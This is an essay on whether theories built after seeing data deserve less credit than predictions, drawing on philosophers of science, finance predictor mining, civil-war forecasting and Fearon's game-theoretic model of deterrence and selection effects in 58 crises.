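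Bayesian arithmetic supports retroduction a little more than Green and Shapiro did. Suppose three models each have a probability of 0.1 and imply that governments will grow, while all other possibilities together have a probability of 0.7 and would give growth a chance of 0.2. The probability of growth is 0.3 + 0.14, or 0.44. Given that governments did grow, the probability of each model rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. The known fact is therefore a reason to take all three models more seriously, even though theorists built them to imply it. It doesn't favour any of them over the other two, and a theorist who wants to choose among them has to find something on which they disagree.

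### When looking first finds better ideas

Economists have treated the dispute as a question about how to organise research. In *The Positive Economics of Methodology*, Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman (1996) built a simple model of scientists who can theorise before or after observing, and asked how society should reward them. According to Chen, they and Maher both concluded that theory should normally come first. Chen's own model includes the possibility that theorists can have better ideas after seeing data, which the earlier work ruled out by assumption.

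In the simplest version, a researcher chooses among 100 ideas, such as investment strategies or explanations of obesity. Each idea has a hidden true quality and a measured quality, which includes random error. Suppose true quality and error both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and theory does not exclude any of the ideas. A researcher who looks at the measurements first and picks the idea with the best one will report a quality of about 3.5 on average. The idea's true quality will average only about 1.8, because the best measurement is usually inflated by random error. A researcher who picks without looking will average 0 on both. Looking first therefore produces a more exaggerated claim but also a better idea.

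Chen also describes a case in which the order makes no difference. A hundred researchers each announce one idea in advance and then test it. Busy readers remember only the idea with the strongest result. They end up with the same idea, and the same exaggeration, as if one researcher had examined all hundred and theorised afterwards.

The order matters again once theories differ in quality. In the fuller version of the model, a good theory can exclude many poor ideas before anyone sees the data, while a bad theory can't exclude any. Readers notice only results above some threshold. If researchers must commit to an idea before seeing the data, those with bad theories seldom reach the threshold, so most published ideas come from good theories. If they can see the data first, a researcher with a bad theory can attach it to whichever idea scored best.

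Chen's "Darwinian Learning" is how much committing first raises the share of published ideas that come from good theories, multiplied by the quality advantage of those ideas. "Statistical Learning" is how much published ideas improve on average, for a given mix of theories, when researchers can see the data. Looking at the data first produces better published ideas exactly when Statistical Learning is larger than Darwinian Learning.

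Chen's simulations show that looking at the data first can lower or raise the average quality of published ideas. In one simulation, half the theories are good, a good theory excludes the worst 98 of 100 ideas, and the data are noisy. Looking first then lowers average quality by 30 per cent. If good theories can exclude only the worst 75 ideas, looking first makes no difference, and if they can exclude fewer, it is better. More data also favour looking first. Chen measures this by the standard deviation of results across ideas, which would be 1 if the results were only noise. Even with the very unequal theories of the first simulation, looking first becomes better when the standard deviation reaches about 1.75, and Chen cites estimates of around 3 for research on stock returns.

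Chen even advises economists not to follow analysis plans written beforehand. Whether that is good advice depends on what they want. Chen assumes that readers are looking for the best idea and care little about exaggeration. But a reader deciding how far to believe a particular model needs to know about the gap between 3.5 and 1.8. Chen also assumes that theories exclude some possibilities and that someone will eventually test the chosen idea on new data. If no one tests economic theories this way, Chen writes, they "might as well be fairy tales", and it hardly matters whether they come before or after the data.

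### Mined and published predictors of stock returns

Finance has enough data to compare theorists with a mechanical search. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, took 199 predictors from academic journals, each a company characteristic that had been associated with higher or lower stock returns. They then built about 29,000 rival predictors by dividing one accounting item, or the change in it, by another. They chose these ratios without economic theory, mostly just avoiding division by zero or negative numbers.

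For each published predictor, they searched the same years of data for ratios that would have produced an average gain or loss of more than twice its standard error. This gave them about 6,000 mined predictors for each published one. They scaled every strategy to earn 1 per cent a month in the original period, then measured its return in later years. The published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original return and the mined ones 51 per cent, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, reports figures from a December 2025 revision of 56 per cent for the published predictors and 50 to 51 per cent for the mined ones.

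The search also found many of the same ideas as the journals. When Chen and colleagues used only data up to 1980, the twenty strongest results all concerned subjects such as investment, share issues and inventories, some of which finance journals took up only decades later. Formal theory did not seem to help. Published predictors with more rigorous mathematical models kept less of their return, although only 25 had a mathematical model at all, which is too few to settle the matter.

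The comparison does not cleanly test theory first against data first, because many researchers had surely seen the returns before they wrote the published papers, and some admitted that they could not explain what they had found. But it is evidence against the assumption that a pattern fitted to old data without a theory will fail on new data.

Chen and colleagues show how much this depends on the data. They also formed 3,160 strategies from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the abbreviations under which shares trade. Some did well in the original periods, but the selected strategies earned roughly nothing afterwards. Someone who saw only the original fit could have mistaken them for strategies based on accounting ratios.

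Even the successful patterns changed over time, as if someone had changed the tickets in Howson's urn halfway through the draws. The accounting measures that looked best in 1980 earned about as much from then until 2004 as they had before 1981, but after 2004 they earned only about 40 per cent as much. *High-Throughput Asset Pricing* (Chen and Dim, 2023), which mined 136,000 strategies, likewise found that predictability was concentrated in the years before 2004, as well as in accounting strategies and small companies.

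### One draw and no agreed urn

A researcher who predicts stock returns has thousands of companies to study and, in this case, a median of about twenty more years of data to test whether the patterns held. Suppose instead that Howson's statistician draws a single ticket and it is black. The best-fitting hypothesis is that every ticket is black, but it makes this draw only twice as probable as the hypothesis that half of them are. After 1,000 draws, the best-fitting hypothesis made the results about four trillion times as probable. Her reasoning and her trust in the urn are the same in both cases.

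The absence of nuclear war between armed rivals is a single observation, and theorists disagree about the process that produced it. Treating each year as a separate observation would help only someone who already knew how the risk in one year was related to the risk in the next. Fiorina and Shepsle described science as the study of regularities, which they contrasted with unique events, so their case for retroduction does not obviously cover this peace. A theorist could answer that the many crises that have ended without nuclear war form a regularity. Models that explain it by fear, by luck or by a lack of anything worth fighting for would then all gain support, like the three models of government growth.

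The later test that Chen requires is also missing. More years of peace would fit most of the models that exist now, and the observation that would refute them is a nuclear war, which nobody wants. But theorising earlier would not have solved this problem. Two strategists could have forecast in 1950 that there would be no nuclear war for the rest of the century, one because he expected deterrence to prevent it and the other because he thought no leader would ever want it, and both forecasts would have been right.

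## The case that what counts is how far a theory could be adjusted

A correct forecast could not have shown which of the two strategists of 1950 understood the peace, but many philosophers still think a successful prediction is a useful sign of something else. It may indicate that the forecaster has a reliable method, or that the theory left little room for adjustment. A reader who could check these things directly would not need the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view weak predictivism and reports Roger White's judgement that it "is not controversial". Its supporters disagree about what a successful prediction indicates, so they judge models built after the event in different ways.

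### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, compared two people who make claims about 100 tosses of an ordinary coin. One watches 99 tosses, then lists the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. The other predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the hundredth toss at about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second.

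Her chance of calling 99 tosses correctly by luck is 2<sup>−99</sup>, or about one in 630 billion billion billion. Suppose we had thought there was one chance in a billion that anyone could foresee coin tosses. After her success, the odds are about 630 billion billion to one in favor of her having a reliable method. The person who read the results back would have matched them with or without such a method, so we should still put the chance that he has one at one in a billion.

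Shorter records are much weaker evidence. A forecaster who calls five yes-or-no events correctly had one chance in 32 of doing so by guessing. If we had given her one chance in a thousand of having a reliable method, we should now raise it only to about 3 per cent. The number of people guessing also matters. If a million people each call ten tosses, about a thousand will get all ten right. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, makes a similar objection to the view that successful predictions show scientific theories to be true, arguing that over a long period, with many competing theorists, some false theories will succeed too.

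Maher thought that scientists had reasoned about the periodic table as his subjects did. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev's table contained 62 elements, with gaps for others he said were still undiscovered. He described three of the missing elements in detail. Most scientists were sceptical until chemists found gallium and then scandium, both of which matched his descriptions. They then became much more confident that the third would turn up, as it did in 1886. Maher argued that if only the quantity of evidence had counted, going from 62 elements to 64 should have made almost no difference. Chemists had doubted that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method. When John Newlands presented a similar scheme in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. In Maher's view, Mendeleev's successes mattered because they showed that the method was good.

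The history is less clear than Maher suggests. Douglas and Magnus (2013) report in *State of the field* that historians and philosophers still disagree about how much the new elements persuaded chemists and how much the table's fit with facts they already knew did.

Maher's mathematical argument also requires that we be unsure whether the method is reliable, since a prediction can't change our view of a method we already trust completely or know to be guesswork. It also requires that the fact that someone made a prediction not be evidence against that prediction. Maher imagines an experimenter who has already tossed the coin 100 times and asks for predictions only if the last toss was tails. Someone who then predicts heads for that toss is certain to be wrong, however many earlier tosses she got right.

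Forecasters may also have a stronger motive to tamper with the evidence. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when the theorist accommodated them than when she predicted them. A political scientist who has publicly forecast that a crisis will end peacefully may be tempted to classify a border clash as something less than war, whereas one who is still building her theory can change the theory instead.

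### Tosses that follow a pattern

The philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, and both people expect the hundredth to continue the pattern. We would then trust the person who had seen the tosses about as much as the person who had predicted them. Lange concluded that the difference in Maher's original case did not come from prediction itself.

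Lange explained it with Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which evidence for one is no reason to believe the others, such as "The sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number." A random-looking list of tosses seems to be another example, so 99 correct entries give us no reason to believe the last. But if somebody predicted the list, we suspect that something we have not noticed connects the entries. When the tosses alternate, we can see the connection without the prediction.

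The deterrence game can be used in both ways. A modeller who studies nine crises and sets the chance of resistance, q, separately for each has produced an arbitrary conjunction. All nine values may fit, but they give no basis for predicting a tenth crisis. Another modeller might notice that one simple rule fits all nine, for instance that q rises with the number of the Defender's troops on the spot. Her model is also post hoc, but the rule's fit to nine cases is some reason to expect it to fit a tenth.

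Lange thinks that theorists who accommodate data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists failed to detect the earth's motion through the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Hendrik Lorentz accounted for this by adding to his theory of electricity and magnetism the assumption that moving objects contract. Evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, or vice versa. Lange believes this was essentially why Einstein rejected the assumption as ad hoc.

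### The wavelength of sodium light

John Worrall asks which part of a theory the evidence supports. His main example, in Worrall (2006), *Theory-Confirmation and History*, is the wave theory of light, whose core claim is that light consists of waves. This core leaves the wavelength of sodium light as a free parameter. A physicist can measure it by shining the light through two narrow slits and looking at the bright and dark bands on a screen. If d is the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen and X the distance from the central bright band to the next, then the wavelength is

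λ = dX/√(X² + D²).

With slits 0.5 mm apart, a screen 1,000 mm away and bands 1.18 mm apart, the wavelength λ comes to about 0.00059 mm. Anyone who already accepts the wave theory has excellent evidence for this wavelength. But the result gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to change their mind, because the physicist would have calculated some wavelength from almost any spacing of the bands. Worrall calls this conditional support, because the data support the specific version of the theory only if its core has independent support.

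Worrall compares this with a defence of creationism that goes back to Philip Gosse. Someone who believes that God created the world in 4004 BC can account for fossils by saying that God made the rocks with those patterns already in them. The creationist can then learn from the fossils which patterns God chose to make, but they are no reason to believe that God created the world in 4004 BC. The logic is the same as for sodium light, but physicists had other evidence for the wave theory.

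A core theory can gain support when a version adjusted to fit one set of data also accounts for another. Once physicists have calculated the wavelength of sodium light from the two-slit experiment, they can use it to predict the bands that the light should produce after passing through a single slit. The wavelength is now fixed, so the prediction could fail. Similarly, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause them. The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory, but the irregularities alone did not, because the two men had chosen the planet to fit them.

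The core also gains support when a known fact follows from it without special adjustment. Mars usually moves eastward against the stars but occasionally appears to stop and go backwards. Ptolemy's followers, who placed the earth at the centre, had to add a smaller circle to Mars's orbit and choose its size and speed to match this motion. In Copernicus's system, the earth and Mars both go round the sun, and Mars seems to go backwards whenever the faster earth overtakes it. Astronomers had known about this motion for centuries, but Worrall counts it as a prediction of Copernicus's theory because Copernicus did not need it to set any part of the theory.

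For Worrall, it therefore matters only whether the theory needed a fact, not whether the theorist used it. This answers Leplin's complaint about making evidence depend on a theorist's thoughts, since two scientists who reach the same theory by different routes have the same support for it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that his account also explains Maher's and Lange's examples better than their own accounts do, and that Maher never found a scientifically important role for the order of theory and evidence.

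Worrall's test depends on a judgement about which assumptions are natural. He admits that even Copernicus's theory does not imply the backward motion by itself. One could assume that Mars sits on a small circle and starts to move round it only when the earth overtakes, exactly hiding the effect. Worrall calls this assumption monstrous, and few astronomers would disagree. Political scientists agree less about which assumptions are natural. Some think a sense of duty belongs in a model of voting, while to others it looks like an artificial addition, similar to Ptolemy's extra circles.

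### Whether a false hypothesis would have passed

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks whether a hypothesis would probably have failed a test had it been false. If so, she calls the test severe. In one of her examples, she adds up her logic students' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, divides by the number of students and gets an average of 1121. The claim that the average is 1121 comes entirely from the data, yet the data could hardly support it better.

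Mayo uses this example to show that Giere's argument is ambiguous. Giere said that a hypothesis built from known facts will fit them no matter what. This is true if it means that Mayo would have found a matching average whatever the scores had been. It is false if it means that the figure of 1121 would have fitted even if the real average had been different, and the fit would be worthless only in this second sense.

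Worrall finds it odd to call the average a hypothesis, since the scores determine it and further tests would be pointless. The example refutes a blanket ban on using data twice, but a game theorist who infers a leader's motives from an outcome has much weaker grounds than a teacher adding up scores.

Searching for correlations is closer to what the game theorist does. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The researchers found several strong correlations. Suppose someone independently tests 100 pairs of unrelated variables, and counts a correlation as significant if chance would produce one that strong only one time in twenty. She should expect about five false findings, and has a 99 per cent chance of at least one. If she then proposes that weaning affects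 nail-biting because that pair was correlated, her hypothesis has passed a test that at least one of the 100 was almost certain to pass. Mayo accepts the traditional statistical rule against forming hypotheses this way after seeing the results.

A researcher can make the same mistake with a single test if she chooses it after looking at the data, and different data would have led her to a different and equally reasonable test. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) calls this a "garden of forking paths" and blames it for many statistically significant results that later fail to hold up. A modeller who tries only one set of assumptions can be in the same position if she would have chosen another set had the war ended differently.

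Critics have pointed out that Mayo seems to define severity in two ways. In the class average example, she asks whether this particular number could fit even if it were wrong. In the correlations example, she asks whether the search could produce some finding even if none were real. She replied that both express a single idea. For a post hoc model, the question about the search is usually more revealing. By that standard, choosing D after a vote to match it is not a severe test of whether people vote from duty.

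### Overfitting and Akaike's score

Statisticians can measure how much freedom a model had. They worry about overfitting, which means matching the accidents of one set of data so closely that the model does worse on new data. Suppose y really equals x, but our measurements contain small errors. When x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, we record y as 0, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.2. The best-fitting straight line, y = 1.02x + 0.02, misses every point slightly. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers instead of the line's two, can pass through all four points exactly. But when x is 4, the true value of y is 4, and the line gives 4.1 while the cubic gives 6.8.

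In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data from the same source. We take the version of the model that fits best, calculate the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, and subtract the number of adjustable parameters, k:

score = log-likelihood − k.

Suppose a model with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20 and one with six has −18. The larger model fits better, since it makes the data about 7.4 times as probable. But subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives the larger model a score of −24 and the smaller one −22, so we should expect the smaller one to predict better. The larger model would need a log-likelihood of −16 to match the smaller one's score.

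In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) used this idea to explain when prediction matters. They suggest that accommodating data is a bad method only if the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. In one example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, we don't need to know who predicted what. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

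Accommodation can also be harmless when there is almost nothing to overfit. Hitchcock and Sober describe a woman who measures her desk at 150 cm with a tape measure and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 cm wide. It would be silly to trust her conclusion less just because she hadn't guessed the width beforehand.

Douglas and Magnus object that the desk and the fitted curve both involve working out a pattern from measurements, which is very different from testing a theory about why the pattern exists. The penalty also covers only the parameters inside the model. A modeller who tries 243 games, each with one free parameter, and publishes the one that fits best will subtract 1 from its score for that parameter and nothing for having tried the other 242 games.

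Counting parameters is not always a good guide, even for prediction. Machine-learning researchers have found models that fit noisy data exactly and still do well on new data, which they call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only if we expect simpler models to generalise better. If overfitting means doing worse on new data, these models haven't overfitted, but we can find that out only by testing them on new data.

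### The price of allowing many outcomes

Bayesian calculations penalise flexible theories without counting parameters. Suppose a flexible theory gives each of ten outcomes a probability of 0.1, while a rigid theory gives one of them a probability of 1. If that outcome occurs, the evidence favours the rigid theory by ten to one. If we had thought the two theories equally probable beforehand, the rigid one would now have a probability of about 0.91 and the flexible one about 0.09.

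Setting the flexible theory's parameter after the event, so that it too gives the outcome a probability of 1, does not make it as probable as the rigid theory. The flexible theory began with a probability of 0.5, shared among ten possible settings, so the chosen setting began with only 0.05. The rigid theory began with 0.5, so it is still ten times more probable, even though both now fit the outcome equally well. Howson, who agreed with Keynes, used this kind of reasoning to explain why predictions seem to count for more than accommodations.

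This penalty depends on how widely a theory spreads probability across the possible outcomes, and a model with many parameters may not spread it widely. A game with six parameters could imply peace for nearly every combination of their values. Akaike's score would subtract 6, while a Bayesian would hardly penalise the game. But the Bayesian must judge how probable each combination was before the event, and a modeller who already knows the outcome may favour the combinations that produce it.

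### How civil war models do on new cases

Civil wars are common enough for researchers to check directly whether a model has overfitted, using out-of-sample tests on cases that played no part in building or adjusting it. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) examined two of the most influential statistical models of civil war, one by James Fearon and David Laitin and the other by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. They compared each variable's statistical significance with how much it improved predictions, and concluded that significance could be a very misleading guide to what matters. They thought political scientists who neglected out-of-sample tests would make little progress beyond saying that income per person and population are important.

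In *Prediction and cross validation*, Kindel (2016) repeated part of the exercise. He divided the data at random into four groups and tested each model on each group after estimating it on the other three. He scored a model by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Collier and Hoeffler's model scored 0.81 and Fearon and Laitin's 0.74, so the patterns in both held beyond the cases used to estimate them. But a model can rank cases fairly well and still be poor at identifying the few in which war will begin.

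In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) tested Fearon and Laitin's model in a harder way, by using it to forecast civil wars from 2000 to 2009, when there were 33 outbreaks. Fearon and Laitin could not have fitted the model to those years because their data ended in 1999. Ward and colleagues counted a forecast of war whenever a country's estimated risk passed a threshold.

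| Risk threshold | Outbreaks correctly forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 33 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 15 of 33 | 256 |
| 0.05 | 21 of 33 | 508 |

At a threshold of 0.1, about 95 per cent of the warnings were false. This was partly because of how the researchers turned the model into forecasts. For each country they calculated the chance of at least one outbreak since the start of the decade or the country's last outbreak, whichever was later. Nigeria's figure therefore rose from 0.15 in 2000 to 0.54 in 2004, when war began. A country with a small but steady risk would eventually set off a warning every year. In 2000, before any risk had built up, the model implied about two outbreaks worldwide, and there were three. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that Fearon and Laitin had not set out to forecast anything. But readers who thought their significant variables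 explained when wars begin would have expected the model to do better.

Forecasting also makes it harder to choose an explanation to suit the case. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, many commentators credited social media. Ward and his co-authors point out that unemployment, slow growth, ageing dictators and religious divisions were older explanations that also applied. A forecaster would have had to decide beforehand which of these mattered and where.

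Some later models did better. The same team built one that made monthly forecasts up to six months ahead, and found it about as accurate on future events as on the previous ten years, as we would expect if it had not overfitted. Jack Goldstone and his co-authors, studying political instability more broadly, found that the type of regime predicted its onset better than economic conditions, population or geography. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and two colleagues used conditions in 242 communities in 2008 to model violence in 2010, then compared the model's forecasts with what happened in 2012. The model correctly predicted up to 88 per cent of the violence, but with so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only 33 to 50 per cent.

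Researchers can spoil even an out-of-sample test by using it too often. Each time they adjust a model after seeing how it does on the test cases, those cases become part of the data they are fitting. In 2016 David Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, predicted civil wars better than older statistical models. According to *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, they had used the same procedure both to tune the model and to measure its accuracy, and their conclusions did not hold once the two steps were separated.

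### A game fitted to one event

A theorist who has built a game to explain the absence of nuclear war has no second nuclear age to test it on, and Akaike's score doesn't help either. If she sets q so that peace is certain, the log-likelihood is 0, and subtracting 1 for the parameter gives a score of −1. The crude theory in which states attack at random one time in ten has no free parameter and scores about −0.1. A coin toss between peace and war scores about −0.7. The game's lower score is no reason to reject it, because Akaike's result is meant for large samples. With a single observation, the penalty for one parameter is greater than any possible improvement in fit over the coin.

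The Bayesian penalty applies to a single event, but it is usually small when the only possible outcomes are peace and war. A theory that makes them equally likely loses to one that makes peace certain by a factor of only two. The deterrence game, which gave peace a probability of 0.9 before anyone set q, loses by a factor of about 1.1. The theorist could make the comparison more demanding by also explaining why the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and repeatedly confronted each other, since the theory could then be wrong in many more ways.

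Maher's argument gives the game no support from an outcome its author already knew, though she may have a good record of forecasting other things by the same method. Mayo's standard is easier to apply, even without exact probabilities. The game's fit to the peace is not a severe test, because some value of q would have fit even if deterrence had played no part in the peace.

Worrall's approach is the most useful for a single event because it leads us to look for evidence elsewhere. If the game is right, we may be able to infer from the peace what q, G and L must have been. But we would have to study other decisions to learn whether leaders really weigh gains against the risk of resistance, and then argue that they reason the same way about nuclear weapons.

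A defender of the game could also claim that the peace follows from it almost without adjustment, as Mars's backward motion follows from Copernicus's theory. Physicists can estimate the destruction of a nuclear war without asking whether one has occurred. If the destruction makes L vastly greater than G, the game yields peace for almost any value of q, so the theorist hardly needs to choose one. This would be an advantage over a game that yields peace only for a narrow range of q. But the argument assumes that the Defender's threat to resist remains at least as believable when the destruction is greater, and some deterrence theorists dispute this. The rival theory that no leader ever wanted such a war also yields peace almost without adjustment.

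## The reply from novel hypotheses and non-trivial results

Green and Shapiro charge that formal theorists merely fit models to known facts. The theorists' main reply is that a modeller may well begin with a known outcome, but the assumptions that yield it usually have other consequences too. Some are hypotheses that nobody had proposed. Others are non-trivial results, which follow from the assumptions although nobody built them in and few people would have guessed them. A theorist who wants to show that her account of the nuclear peace is better than its rivals needs it to have a further consequence that they lack.

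### Surprising theorems and new hypotheses

*Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, describes a model by Randall Calvert in which a leader does better to surround herself with advisers who usually take her side. People often assume the opposite, that leaders decide better when they listen to advisers who disagree.

Suppose a leader thinks a policy has a 70 per cent chance of being good, and will go ahead if the chance is above one half. A loyal adviser objects to 1 per cent of good policies and 20 per cent of bad ones. A habitual critic objects to 80 per cent of good policies and 99 per cent of bad ones. If the critic objects, the chance that the policy is good falls only to 65 per cent, and the leader goes ahead. If the loyal adviser objects, it falls to about 10 per cent and she drops the policy. The critic's approval would raise her estimate more than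 the loyal adviser's would, but she already intended to go ahead, so only the loyal adviser can change her decision.

This conclusion holds for any leader who reasons this way from these numbers. It may be false of real presidents, who might enjoy agreement too much to notice when it stops. A surprising result can also be a mistake. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow admit that a surprising equilibrium they published in 1997 with Ethan Zorick came from a mathematical error. The error came to light because all their assumptions were explicit.

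A new hypothesis may be trivial. Perhaps nobody has ever proposed that states hold fewer summits in August, but confirming it would not help anyone choose between theories of war. Woosang Kim and Morrow's model of rising and declining powers produced more useful hypotheses. In the model, war is not especially likely when the challenger and the leading state are roughly equal, although many scholars had thought it most likely then. The challenger's rate of growth also makes no difference. War is more likely when the declining state dislikes risk and the challenger accepts it. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow report that the evidence supported all three hypotheses and that the two about equality and growth were new. However, those two are hypotheses of little or no effect, and a study with rough measures can easily miss an effect that exists.

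### How an alliance can make threats look weaker

Powell defended formal work with the example of Fearon (1994), *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. Most scholars believed that a state's threats work better when it is stronger than its opponent or cares more about the issue. Fearon used a game-theoretic model to argue that in a crisis the opposite can happen.

The game has four steps. A challenger decides whether to threaten a smaller state, the protégé. A defender decides whether to answer with a threat of its own, for instance by mobilising troops. The challenger then either backs down or acts on its threat. If it acts, the defender either fights or gives way. General deterrence succeeds if the challenger never makes the first threat. Immediate deterrence succeeds if the challenger makes it but backs down after the defender responds. A leader who backs down in public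 suffers a penalty, such as criticism at home, known as an audience cost.

Imagine 50 opportunists, who value the prize at 1, and 50 determined challengers, who value it at 4. Backing down costs either kind 1. If the protégé has no ally, they put the chance that the defender will resist at 0.3. An opportunist who plans to back down if resisted then expects

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4,

so it makes the threat, and so do the determined challengers. An alliance raises the chance of resistance to 0.7. The opportunist now expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and stays out. A determined challenger expects at least 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5, and still makes the threat.

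Suppose that all 50 opportunists would back down if the defender resisted, but only 10 of the 50 determined challengers would. Without an alliance, all 100 make threats, and resistance would turn back 60 per cent of them. With an alliance, only the 50 determined challengers make threats, and resistance would turn back 10, or 20 per cent. (The defender may not resist every time, but the percentages stay the same if it cannot tell the two kinds apart.) The alliance has prevented half the challenges, but a historian who studied only crises would see that threats made on behalf of allies usually fail, and might conclude that alliances are useless or harmful.

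This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by observing an unrepresentative sample of cases. It is strongest when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Fearon shows that the defender's counterthreat then fails every time it is made, because any challenger it could have stopped has already decided not to make a challenge.

In the full model, neither side knows the other's value for war. The defender's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −k and 0, and it loses a if it gives up the issue. The chance that it would rather fight than concede is therefore a/k. If k is 10, the chance is 0.2 for an issue worth 2 and 0.5 for an issue worth 5. As a/k rises, challengers make fewer threats, but the chance that a challenger who makes one will persist rises or stays the same.

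Fearon concluded that signs of the defender's interest that are visible before a crisis, such as an alliance, should be associated with general deterrence success and immediate deterrence failure. Signs that appear only during the crisis should be associated with immediate deterrence success, because the challenger could not have taken them into account when it made its threat. The usual theory does not include this distinction.

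### The test on 58 crises

Fearon tested these hypotheses on 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. In each, a defender had answered a challenger's threat to a protégé with a threat of its own. The challenger backed down in 34 of them. In the other 24, Fearon could see whether the defender then fought, and so which signs of interest predicted fighting. He expected defenders' threats to fail more often when signs that predicted fighting were present, and to succeed more often when signs that predicted giving way were present.

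| Sign of the defender's interest | Correlation with fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with the threat succeeding (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the protégé | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Close to the protégé geographically | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade with the protégé | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplied to the protégé | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The sign reverses for alliances, geography and arms. Arms are an odd case because defenders that supplied more of them were less likely to fight. Fearon suggests that some governments send weapons as an easy substitute for a real commitment. Trade went against the hypothesis. Its correlation with success was close to zero, but in an analysis that controlled for other conditions, defenders that traded more with the protégé were significantly more likely to succeed. Fearon called this anomalous and suggested that challengers might have overlooked what trade implied,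 though he thought all four measures very crude.

Most of these correlations are small. With 58 cases, chance alone would often produce one as large as −0.12. The effect of alliances became statistically significant only in the fuller analysis, which used nine variables. Its estimate implies that an alliance divides the odds of success by about 1,400, which is too large to take literally. Estimates that large often indicate that the analysis has too many variables for its data.

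The results for military power were stronger. When a minor power challenged a protégé of a major power, the major power's threat succeeded in 18 of 20 crises. Defenders' threats succeeded in 16 of the other 38 crises. (Fearon's text has 34, but his significance test matches 38.) After 1945, threats succeeded in 12 of 15 crises when the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of 9 when it did not.

Fearon argued that states avoid challenging a powerful defender over anything it obviously cares about, and test it where its interest is less clear and a firm response gives them new information. The defender shared a border with the protégé in only one of the 15 nuclear cases, compared with five of the nine others. Fearon did not think that challengers had suddenly noticed how strong their opponents were, or that they had backed down for fear of nuclear attack. He found at most two crises in which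 a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger.

Fearon also expected threats to fail more often between states that had already faced each other in a crisis, since both had shown that they cared about the issue. He reports that immediate deterrence failed in 2 of 18 crises between states with no earlier crisis and in 18 of 40 between states that had had one. These figures add up to only 20 of the 24 failures, so at least one must be too low, but correcting them would probably not remove the difference.

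### Which results were already in print

The alliance result was not strictly a prediction. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, had studied 54 crises and reported in their summary that successful deterrence was not systematically associated with alliances, although allied defenders were more willing to fight if deterrence failed. According to Fearon, they also reported that alliances had a negative effect on success and briefly explained it by a selection effect. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, credits them with the core of the argument. He added that it must apply to every sign of interest visible before a crisis, so anyone who uses it to explain an awkward result for alliances must also apply it when discussing trade.

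Huth and Russett used the selection effect to accommodate a correlation they had just found. Fearon's case is better because he did not need the correlation to set anything in his model. The correlation follows from the penalty for backing down and the assumption that challengers consider what they can see. By Worrall's standard, it can therefore count as use-novel evidence, even though Fearon already knew about it.

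The hypothesis about military power looks more like accommodation. Huth had already found that threats succeeded more often when the balance of forces favoured the defender. If strength only makes a defender seem more likely to fight, the model implies that these threats should succeed less often, for the same reason that it does with alliances. Fearon matched Huth's finding by adding that challengers choose smaller issues when they face stronger defenders. This is plausible, and he derived it in a simpler version of the game where the challenger chooses the issue. But the two effects work in opposite directions, and a theorist who did not know the data could not easily have said which would be larger.

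Huth had also reported that threats failed more often after an earlier crisis in which the defender had either bullied the challenger or caved in. Fearon noticed that Huth was comparing these cases with states that had had no earlier crisis. Whether the defender had bullied or caved in made no clear difference, so the earlier crisis itself seemed to matter. The model had led him to look there, and the result was a new interpretation of a known correlation.

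The reversal for geography seems the most likely of the results to be new, but it is also among the weakest. Geography's correlation with failure is small, and its estimated effect in the fuller analysis is only 1.2 times its standard error.

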